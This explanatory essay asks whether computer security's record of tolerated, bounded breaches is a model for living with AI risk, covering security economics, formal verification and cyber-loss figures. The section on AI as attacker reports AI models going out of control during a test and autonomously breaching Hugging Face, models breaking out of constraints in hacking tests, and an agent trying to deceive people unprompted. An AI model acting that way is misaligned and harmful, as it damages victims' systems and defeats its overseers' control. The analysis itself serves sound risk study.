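# Cybersecurity as a model for living with AI risk

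## The comparison between AI risk and computer security

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized use. Its practitioners have never solved the problem, and few expect to. Attackers break into companies, hospitals and governments every day, and defenders spend heavily to keep most of them out. Yet no single incident has done damage that a society could not recover from. This record has made the field a common reference point in the debate about artificial intelligence. If people can live with permanently insecure computers, perhaps they can also live with AI systems that sometimes go wrong or fall into the wrong hands. Supporters and critics of the comparison disagree mainly about whether the conditions that keep cyberattacks survivable would still exist if the attacker were an AI.

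A ransomware attack on the state of Nevada is an ordinary example of what "unsolved but tolerated" means in practice. In such attacks, intruders lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. A state employee downloaded malicious software by mistake in May 2025, and the state did not discover the attack until August. According to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, state workers went on paid leave, residents could not get their driver's licences, and employers could not run background checks on new hires. Full restoration took nearly a month. Insurance covered the recovery cost, which was at least $1.5 million, and the state then released an after-action report.

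This was a bad month for the people of Nevada, but it ended, and the state went back to running its services on computers with no assurance that the same thing would not happen again. Computer security follows this pattern worldwide. Breaches never stop, organisations pay continually for defence, and the harm from each incident stays limited. People have come to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and then live with it.

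A few terms recur in any account of such incidents. A breach is an incident in which someone or something gains access to a computer system without permission. Many breaches begin with a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and a patch is a change to software that removes it. Much of the daily business of security is a race between people writing exploits and people writing and installing patches. (In Nevada the way in was an employee's mistake, for which no software company can issue a patch.)

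The central term on the AI side is misaligned AI, which means an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. In their essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. No one intends harm, and the robot follows the order literally. Most misalignment does little damage, as when a chatbot is rude. The difficult case for the comparison is a misaligned AI that can plan, conceal its actions and attack at least as well as skilled human teams.

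### Three roles for AI in an attack

The phrase "AI attack" covers people attacking with AI, people attacking AI systems, and an AI that is itself the attacker. These situations have little in common beyond the technology.

The most familiar of these is people attacking with AI. For years, as Richard Werner recalls in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an "AI-powered attack" mostly meant a person using AI tools to write better phishing emails or look for vulnerabilities faster. Phishing means tricking people by email into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no step of such a campaign (scanning social media profiles, picking targets, writing personal messages, using the stolen passwords) is malicious on its own. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude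 that the defence still belongs in email filters, browser protections and staff training. This use of AI hardly calls for an analogy with computer security, because it is a computer security problem with faster attackers.

In some attacks, the AI system is the target. Someone might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, or trick a company's AI assistant into working against the company. Defenders have to learn about new kinds of weak points, but the attacker is still a person or an organisation, with the usual reasons for attacking or holding back.

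Until recently, an AI that was itself the attacker was only a forecast. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Hugging Face wrote of "the attacker's agents", and it was still natural to assume that some unknown person had set them to work. Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models, which had gone out of control during a test, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

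The damage to Hugging Face's servers stayed the same over those five days. The incident had looked like people attacking with AI, but it turned out to be AI attacking without people, and Hugging Face could not have told the difference from the traces. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes other cases, disclosed by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models broke out of their constraints during hacking tests. In the institute's case, an agent tried to deceive real people without being told to.

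Existing categories don't fit this role well. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sorted AI threats to critical infrastructure into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation, as SecurityWeek reported. An AI that attacks on its own initiative would presumably fall under the third category, although to the victim it looks like any other intruder. Academic terms have the same problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional system failures to safety and intentional adversarial actions to security. A capable misaligned AI belongs to both, because no human intended the attack, yet the defenders face something that searches for weaknesses and tries another route when one is closed. Engineers who plan for unintended failures can normally assume that those failures won't adapt to get around the safeguards.

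The comparison with computer security is weakest when the AI itself is the attacker, because what security professionals know about attackers is almost entirely about people. Human attackers want money or secrets, try to avoid prison, and can only work so many hours. A criminal using an AI tool still has most of these motives and limits, but a misaligned AI may have none of them.

### The argument for the comparison

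Those who find the precedent reassuring seldom spell out their reasoning in full. It can be written as four premises:

1. Security is adversarial and never finished.
2. Societies live with this.
3. They can live with it because the harm from each incident is bounded.
4. The same bounds, or substitutes for them, will hold for AI.

If all four are true, AI risk can become a stable problem like computer security, one that continually costs money and regularly produces bad news but is survivable.

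The first premise is widely accepted. After Hugging Face closed the hole and replaced the stolen credentials, it told its users that "Security is never finished". Some alignment researchers want their field to adopt the same attitude. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) lists habits worth borrowing from cybersecurity, including overlapping layers of defence, continual updating as threats evolve, and preparing for containment and recovery on the assumption that any system will eventually be breached. The reason, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), is that most AI risks involve an adversary, unlike bad weather or a worn-out machine. The article counts both malicious people and AI agents taking undesired actions as adversaries.

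The same article, however, recommends cybersecurity as a model only for the adversarial side of AI risk. It turns to environmental risk management for another side, which is that the harm may fall on society at large and not on the company that built the system. This difference matters for tolerating risk because Nevada ran the systems that failed and had every reason to protect them better afterwards. An AI developer whose model harms strangers does not automatically have the same reason.

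The second premise is hard to deny as a description of how people behave, and two writers who disagree about nearly everything else on the subject both supply evidence for it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, sees people's tolerance of the risk as a political failure. In Schneier on Security's *What Will It Take?* (2023), he complains that he has waited decades for an incident "big enough" to make policymakers act. They did not act even after 2015, when Chinese military hackers took personal information about some 22 million Americans with security clearances from a US government agency. The mathematician and cryptographer Andrew Odlyzko considers the same inaction a sensible ranking of priorities. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said that people treat security as "important but not urgent" in their actual decisions, and he expected good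 progress to continue without radical changes to the internet. The premise requires only that people tolerate the risk. Whether they are right to do so depends on how bad the worst incidents could be.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting it. They expect the defences that societies need against misuse, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, to also protect against misaligned AI, and they favour resilience over drastic restrictions. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, reject the premise for superintelligent systems. They argue that security failures are "unpleasant but tolerable in most cases", whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system would leave no survivors to correct it.

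The words "or substitutes for them" make the premise broader than it might seem. AI could remove a current limit on attackers and also supply a replacement. Hugging Face warned that autonomous tools lower the cost of a long, patient attack. It also used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed in hours what would usually have taken days. Showing that one familiar limit is disappearing is therefore not enough to refute the premise, but its defenders have to name the substitute and show that it works.

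### What "bounded" can mean

The word "bounded" in the third premise has three senses. It can mean that no larger loss has occurred so far, that something prevents a larger loss, or that people can repair the loss, however large it is. Odlyzko relies on all three at different points.

The first sense is about the historical record. In the abstract of "Cybersecurity is not very important", reproduced in Schneier on Security's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Odlyzko observes that the world has "not suffered any of the oft-threatened giant digital catastrophes". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, starts from the same observation in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*. He recalls that in 2010 *The Economist* illustrated cyberwar with a city skyline under attack in the style of 9/11, and that a US defence secretary warned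 of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Neither attack happened, and he asks whether the uneasy balance will last as AI advances.

Thirty years without a catastrophic cyberattack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose that every year carries the same independent chance *p* of such an attack. The probability of thirty years without one is (1 − *p*)^30, which drops below 5 per cent only when *p* exceeds about 9.5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of nearly one in ten. It is weaker still as evidence about AI, because it consists almost entirely of attacks by humans.

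Odlyzko told the interviewer that countermeasures by companies and the police keep online crime "within bounds", and that criminals almost always want data or money and have no wish to destroy systems. This is a claim about what causes losses to stay limited, and it can apply to AI if the same causes are present there. If crime stays limited because criminals want to get paid, the explanation doesn't cover an attacker with no use for money.

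Odlyzko said there would "surely" be a Cyber Pearl Harbor one day, but he is calm about cybersecurity, largely because he thinks societies can prepare to recover from a cyberattack much as they would from an earthquake or a solar storm. On this view, even an enormous loss can be bounded, as long as people can restore what they had. That requires a society still able to carry out the repairs. A loss is unrecoverable when people can no longer restore what they had or correct the mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, and that this would also prevent people from learning from accidents, which is how other industries became safer.

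Anyone who wants to extend the third premise to AI therefore has to name the specific bounds, meaning the features of the world that limit how much harm one incident can do. In computer security, four bounds account for most of the limit. Most attackers have motives that steer them away from pure destruction. The largest operations take so much skill and time that only national governments and a few well-funded groups can carry them out. Failures tend to stay separate, so an intrusion into one U.S. state's systems does not close government offices in the other forty-nine. And victims recover, as Nevada did within a month.

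Each of these needs its own test because each could fail for a different reason. Motive depends on what the attacker wants, and a misaligned AI may want something no criminal ever wanted. AI can lower costs for both attackers and defenders, so it matters which side gains more. Separateness depends on the AI systems as well as the systems under attack, because thousands of copies of one model share its flaws. Recovery depends on what the attacker destroyed and whether the defenders have fully removed the attacker. Evidence on one point settles little about the others. For example, attacks could become very cheap and remain tolerable if victims could always rebuild.

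The four are also not fully independent of one another. Nevada's technicians could restore their systems without interference once they had dealt with the intruders, who had other victims to turn to and little to gain from fighting over this one. An attacker with a reason to stay and no wages to pay might keep breaking things as fast as people repaired them.

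## Why computer security stays unsolved and why people accept it

The argument for comparing AI risk to cybersecurity began with the premises that security is never finished and that societies live with this. The explanation is partly technical, since nobody knows how to find every flaw in a large system, and partly economic. Organisations stop paying for defence long before they run out of flaws to fix, and by their own accounts they are often right to stop.

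### Why flaws persist

A defender has to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, illustrated this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In a version of his example, an operating system contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug in that time. A defender who pays for 10 million hours of testing finds about 10,000. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1 in 100, even though the defender has done ten thousand times as much work.

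Real searches are less lopsided, because both sides tend to look in the same promising places. The asymmetry also applies mainly to getting in. Once inside, an intruder has to avoid every alarm, and Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that attackers seldom get in without leaving traces. He saw some benefit in tangled "spaghetti code", since intruders who add their own software to it often make mistakes.

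The number of possible ways into a system keeps growing with the amount of code. Odlyzko's interviewer recalled early operating systems of under 50,000 lines. By the time they spoke, the major ones were approaching 100 million, and one version of Linux was near 500 million. Odlyzko said companies have also lost the clear boundary that a firewall used to protect, because their systems are now intertwined with those of suppliers and customers and with employees' own devices.

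Much of any program is code its author didn't write. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates this with glibc, the library that most Linux programs use for basic jobs such as handling text and memory. A plain C program that uses glibc on an ordinary PC processor runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code as it would with a simpler library on a simpler chip. The routine that compares two pieces of text grows from 14 instructions in the simple version to 316 in the one Leip had to analyse, which glibc's developers had tuned for speed.

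Old software stays in use because replacing it is expensive and because newer software depends on its quirks. The programming language Python appeared in 1991 and still has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that, in practice, "Python" means whatever a program called CPython does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate CPython's functions one by one into a language for machine-checked proofs. With 16 per cent of the program done, the work had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

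No general tool can separate every harmful program from every harmless one, either. Fred Cohen, who did some of the first research on computer viruses, proved this in the 1980s. Suppose someone has written a detector that can correctly report whether any given program is a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the detector reports a virus, and spreads if the detector reports that it is harmless. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist. Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

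Cohen's result rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A cautious detector could still block every program it cannot show to be safe, though it would also block many harmless ones. The result also does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

### Who pays for a flaw

Technical difficulty does not fully explain why computer security stays unsolved, because people leave even well-understood flaws in place. In a buffer overrun, for example, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control. Odlyzko pointed out that engineers know how to eliminate this vulnerability but have not done so.

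Anderson argued that flaws persist because the people who could fix them often do not bear the resulting losses. In the United States, he noted, a bank had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

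The mismatch is worse when the victim is a stranger. In 2016, attackers assembled the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Schneier on Security recounts that they took over millions of internet-connected gadgets that still had their default passwords, and used them to disable major internet platforms in North America and Europe. The owners hardly noticed, and the manufacturers had already been paid. Either group could have prevented the attack cheaply, but neither had much reason to.

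Buyers could in principle change this by paying more for secure products, but most cannot tell which products are secure. Anderson drew this argument from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. If buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. A software company that spends an extra year on security likewise struggles to charge extra for it. It may also lose the market to a rival that shipped first, since people prefer software that others already use. Schneier names two older systems with better security, Multics and DomainOS, that failed commercially in this way.

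### How much security is worth buying

Even a firm that bears the whole cost of a breach should leave some of the risk in place. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, gave the standard account of how much in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm faces a breach with probability *v* if it spends nothing extra, and the breach would cost it *L*. Spending an amount *z* on security lowers the probability to *S(z)*. The firm chooses *z* to maximise its expected savings minus what it spends:

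(*v* − *S(z)*)*L* − *z*

The best amount to spend on security is the amount at which one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss, because any further spending costs more than it saves.

One simple form of the breach probability is *S(z)* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *z* is security spending in millions of dollars and *a* measures how productive that spending is. If *v* is 0.6, *a* is 1 and the loss is $10 million, the firm should spend until 6/(*z* + 1)² = 1, which gives *z* = √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million. The probability of a breach is then 0.6/2.45, or about 0.245.

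So a firm that calculates correctly still accepts a nearly one in four chance of losing $10 million. Its expected loss has fallen from $6 million to about $2.45 million, and another million dollars of security would reduce it by only about $0.71 million. To bring the probability of a breach down to 1 per cent, the firm would have to spend $59 million, almost six times what the breach would cost. If the original probability had been 10 per cent or lower, the firm should have spent nothing.

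Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of functions they studied, including the one above, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the loss the firm would expect without any extra security. In the example, that limit is about $2.2 million, and the firm spends 24 per cent of its expected loss.

The ceiling holds for any smooth function *S* in which each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, which means that ln *S* is convex. Let *S\** be the breach probability at the best spending *z\**, where the slope of ln *S* is −1/(*S\*L*). A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so at zero spending ln *v* ≥ ln *S\** + *z\**/(*S\*L*). Rearranging, and writing *x* for *S\**/*v*, gives *z\** ≤ *vL* · *x* ln(1/*x*). Since *x* ln(1/*x*) is at most 1/*e*, *z\** cannot exceed *vL*/*e*.

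Without that condition, the ceiling does not hold. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that Gordon and Loeb's more general assumptions allow cases in which the best level of spending is as high as half of the loss. The clearest exceptions are protections that are useless unless bought in full. If a $5 million replacement system eliminated the risk and smaller sums achieved nothing, the firm in the example should buy it, even though the price is 83 per cent of its expected loss.

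The model also assumes that the firm pays for the entire breach. Relaxing that assumption lets us measure the effect Anderson described. Suppose that half of the $10 million loss falls on customers and the firm counts only its own half. Its best spending drops to about $0.73 million, and the probability of a breach rises to about 0.35. That spending is best for the firm, but it leaves the firm and its customers together about $0.3 million worse off.

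Gordon and Loeb's model makes two further assumptions that matter for AI. It assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. It also assumes that the loss is finite, and Gordon and Loeb did not mean it to cover catastrophes. The model therefore explains why it is sensible for firms to tolerate ordinary breaches, but it cannot justify tolerating a loss from which nobody would recover.

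### Makeshift security as a reasonable choice

Gordon and Loeb's reasoning concerns one firm, and Odlyzko has made a similar case for society as a whole. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, Odlyzko (2010) observed that security experts had been announcing a crisis for thirty years while the world economy did well on insecure computers. He concluded that "human beings are incapable of building secure systems" and could not live with them anyway, because people want a flexibility in their work and private lives that strictly secure systems would not allow. He preferred to accept insecurity and work out how to prosper with it. He noted that societies already do this with cars, which killed more people in the United States every month than the attacks of 11 September 2001.

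Odlyzko's favourite example is the signature sent by fax. In the 1980s, technologists were working on digital signatures that nobody could forge, while businesses adopted fax signatures, which almost anybody could forge. This worked because a forged fax seldom did much harm on its own. The deal usually also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, which a forger would have had to fake as well. Odlyzko thinks most practical security works like this, by tying computers to slower and older institutions. Adding a paper record to an electronic voting machine, for instance, lets officials recount the votes when they distrust the machine.

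From these cases he concluded, against the usual teaching, that engineers should "build dirty", with many logs, overlapping checks and a mixture of different components, so that an attacker can never fully understand the system. By 2019 he was calling the general method "chewing gum and baling wire", in the abstract that Schneier on Security reproduced.

Odlyzko describes well how people have coped, but much of what he describes depends on the attackers' limitations. He says that they are human and fallible, with limited resources, and that large crimes need accomplices, such as money launderers, who also make mistakes. Slow procedures and confusing code are a good defence against people like that, but may be much less effective against an attacker with the patience to read all of the code.

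Schneier also complains that policy makers failed to act after the attacks that followed Mirai. In the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit bureau, Chinese military hackers stole the personal information of 147 million Americans. Later, in the attack known as Sunburst, Russian intelligence broke into thousands of sensitive networks. Schneier thinks policy makers fail to act partly because even spectacular breaches leave 99.9 per cent of the country unaffected. But he also thinks lawmakers won't act until they believe something better is possible, and that engineers have not yet given them a working example.

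Odlyzko and Schneier agree that societies could have had more security and chose not to. Which of them is right depends on who made that choice and who bore the consequences. The Gordon-Loeb model supports Odlyzko where a company risks its own money. It doesn't support him in the Equifax case, because most of the 147 million people whose records were stolen had never chosen the company to hold them. Schneier also doubts that past tolerance is a guide to the future. When he posted Odlyzko's abstract, he added that computers which can act physically will make security "a matter of life and death". He was worried about cars and machinery, but the concern applies equally to AI systems that control them.

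### Whether insecurity is permanent

Both writers assumed that most software would stay insecure for the foreseeable future. That assumption is now less likely to hold, because AI can do much of the work of proving software correct.

The method is called formal verification. Engineers first write a precise description of how the machine behaves. They then write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Finally, someone proves that every possible run of the program on that machine meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone wrote them.

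AI suits this work unusually well. Language models make things up, but Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that this does no harm when the checker rejects every invalid proof and forces the model to try again. He expected AI to change the economics of the whole field. Ten months later, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic, working with the formal methods company Theorem, had used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

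The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. Each test is a small program that passes the input to one part of a library. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, memory misuse or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are too many such inputs to test individually, since they number more than 2^500,000,000 and a machine trying a billion every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 2^90.

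The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Claude also found and patched bugs that years of testing had missed. Claude could not prove some programs safe, and Anthropic published their specifications.

This is an answer to Anderson's arithmetic, because a proof rules out every bug of a given kind at once, while a defender who finds bugs one at a time will probably miss the one that the attacker finds. Memory-handling errors are among those that these proofs rule out. Microsoft and Google have each reported that such errors cause about 70 per cent of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their major products.

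Claude's results fall well short of showing that these libraries are secure. A library that never crashes can still give a wrong answer, for example by accepting a forged certificate, and a specification about crashes does not cover that. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part of the work is writing specifications and choosing assumptions. A complete specification may not exist for some software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a program to a car, where engineers can state exactly what the engine should do but have no formula for a good seat.

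Proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware and configuration. Claude's proofs concern programs running alone on a simplified model of a RISC-V chip, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Leip notes, quoting Anthropic's own account. Leip's team at the security firm Zellic and a partner called V12 have since proved a security property of a complete program on x86. That proof assumes one specific processor, default library settings, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. Attackers look for situations in which such assumptions fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, they read one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in the neighbouring row flip, which cannot happen in the idealised memory of a typical proof.

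Some of these limits are receding quickly. In November 2026, a team at Google proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, on the ARM-type processors that phones use (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). These properties are much stronger than not crashing. For example, an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. However, the proof covers a small test program built on Signal's code, leaves out key generation, and assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

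A proof that Signal's code was secure would not have prevented its best-known leak. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group. The encryption worked, but one of the officials had added a journalist to the group by mistake. The Nevada intrusion also depended on a human mistake, because the intruders got in when an employee downloaded the wrong software. Odlyzko had already noticed that far more attacks were relying on deceiving people. Proofs will probably speed up that shift, since attackers who can no longer exploit the code will target its users.

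Mistakes in the specification can also go unnoticed for a long time. Keles recalls that the compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4, two of the field's most admired achievements, still had bugs after extensive expert review. Gunton describes a newer case, SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Succinct Labs announced in October 2025 that it was having the system's core parts verified. The work established strong properties for certain parts, but people later found gaps beyond the limitations already known.

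Proofs could in principle solve the problem of buyers who cannot judge security, because anyone can run the checker. But the checker confirms only that the program meets its specification, and a customer who could not judge the program probably cannot judge 26,000 lines of specification either. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and he wants people to stop using the phrase without saying which properties they have verified. Otherwise buyers could end up with no more reason to trust the label than to trust a seller's word in Akerlof's used-car market.

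Companies that sell verification are more hopeful. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* raises the possibility that security will no longer depend on a race to patch the next vulnerability. For some software this seems right. A program stays free of the flaws its proof excludes as long as nobody changes it and the hardware behaves as described. When developers do change the program, AI can redo the proof at a falling cost. "Permanently insecure" is therefore already too strong a description of certain widely used components, but it still fits whole organisations, which consist of old and new software, hastily chosen settings, and people. The incentives have not changed either. The remedy for buffer overruns was available for decades, but most companies that could have used it had other priorities.

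Proofs may be most valuable for the few components that everything else relies on. Odlyzko suggested in his interview that engineers verify the small systems needed for reliable backups, so that an organisation can rebuild even if an attacker has ruined everything else. Engineers could also verify the sandbox, the software that limits what a program can reach. Developers test AI models inside sandboxes, and a proof could show that the sandbox's code has no flaw that would let a model escape. Proving something about the model itself is much harder. A proof checker needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for "pursues only the ends its developers intended".

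## How large cyber harms have been

Societies tolerate insecure computers because they assume they can bear the losses. The available figures mostly support this assumption for an ordinary year, although most of them have large known errors. They are much less useful for estimating losses in the worst year, which matters more for the comparison with AI.

### Losses in an ordinary year

Americans who lose money online can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Those losses were five times the 2020 figure, but only about 0.07 per cent of American national income.

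Most of this money has little to do with breaches. About 85 per cent of it was lost to fraud, such as fake investment schemes in which victims send the money themselves. Losses in the five categories the FBI groups as cyber threats, which include data breaches, ransomware and botnets, total $518 million. A separate category for stolen personal data accounts for another $1.3 billion.

The ransomware figure of $32 million is certainly too low. The FBI normally leaves out lost business, lost wages, ruined equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in ransoms for the same year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis covers the whole world, but that can hardly explain a 25-fold gap.

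The FBI also labeled $893 million of the 2025 losses as related to AI. The label only means that the complaint mentions AI, so the total excludes cases where the victim didn't notice that AI was used and includes some where the victim wrongly thought it was.

Britain's official estimate is much higher relative to the economy. The UK government's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) puts the yearly cost to businesses at £14.7 billion, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. The figure comes from *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025) by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. KPMG used a government survey to estimate that almost 85,000 British businesses a year suffer an attack that does some harm and costs at least £500. It multiplied that number by an average cost per attack, which it took mostly from American incidents.

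KPMG's result is probably too high for small firms. Its average for a firm with fewer than ten employees is about £153,000, and such firms account for £10.7 billion of the £14.7 billion. In the government's survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive harmful attack was £500. KPMG considers the survey answers too low because many firms don't track these costs, but its American data come from attacks serious enough to become public.

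The result is probably too low for large firms because KPMG used the geometric mean to average the cost of attacks. It did so because a few attacks cost vastly more than the rest, and the geometric mean reduces the influence of extreme values. This average describes a typical attack well, but multiplying it by the number of attacks does not give the total loss. Suppose nine firms lose £100,000 each and a tenth firm loses £100 million. Their losses total £100.9 million, but the geometric mean is about £200,000, and ten times that is only £2 million.

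KPMG's figures imply that cyber attacks cost large British companies less than £0.9 billion a year in total. In 2025, a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost more than twice as much.

KPMG calls its total indicative. The UK government also warns against adding the total to other estimates it commissioned, such as £1 billion to £8.5 billion a year for the theft of intellectual property. Still, the total would have to be a vast underestimate for ordinary losses to be unaffordable. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be 1.5 per cent of British GDP, a serious loss but one a country can sustain.

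Ransom payments are easier to count, because they leave traces at banks and on public cryptocurrency ledgers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, collects the reports that banks must file about suspicious transactions. According to its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), ransoms peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024, after police disrupted two of the largest gangs. These totals include some payments that victims attempted but never completed, and exclude any that banks didn't notice.

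For 2024 Chainalysis found $892 million, which is reasonably close to FinCEN's total, but the median payment differed greatly, at $155,257 in FinCEN's data and $12,738 in Chainalysis's. Presumably banks seldom report small payments.

Ransoms are a small and shrinking part of the harm. In 2025, 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low, even though the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half, according to The Record. Victims who refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and found that the median payment had fallen while the average recovery cost had risen.

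Defence costs far more than ransoms. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, forecast worldwide spending on information security of $213 billion for 2025. By September 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog, it expected $247.5 billion for 2026, about 0.2 per cent of world income. Gartner counts the products and services that organisations buy, so its figures leave out most of the cost of their own security staff. They also leave out the time that everyone else spends on passwords and updates.

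### The most expensive attacks

NotPetya is, by most accounts, the most expensive cyberattack on record. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid the malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread by itself to companies far outside Ukraine. The drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the shipping company Maersk each lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

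The usual figure for NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of *Wired* in 2018. The White House did not publish its calculation. Greenberg also listed the losses of six badly hit companies, which add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of what everyone else lost.

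The cost of the attack on Change Healthcare is more certain, because its owner, UnitedHealth Group, had to report it to investors. Change Healthcare handles payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. In February 2024 criminals broke in and locked its systems, and for weeks many hospitals and doctors could not collect the money that insurers owed them. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and put the attack's total cost to the company that year at about $3.1 billion. That total excludes the losses of the clinics and hospitals, to which UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion to keep them running.

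A cyberattack in the late summer of 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's factories for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It modelled the carmaker's lost production and added the losses of its suppliers and dealers, more than 5,000 organisations in all. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* mistakenly gives the £1.9 billion as the cost to the company. The government guaranteed a loan of £1.5 billion, and the Bank of England concluded that the attack had contributed to slower growth in British GDP, as RUSI notes.

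KPMG modelled a hypothetical attack that would disrupt the whole British rail network for a week. It rated the attack as unlikely and estimated the cost at £1.8 billion, slightly less than the cost of the actual attack on one carmaker.

No attack of 2026 appears to have a published cost above NotPetya's $10 billion, which was about 0.01 per cent of world income in 2017. A faulty update accidentally released by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005.

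### Deaths

Investigators have linked very few individual deaths to cyberattacks. Such deaths are hard to recognise because a slow test result or a missing record is rarely the only reason a hospital patient dies.

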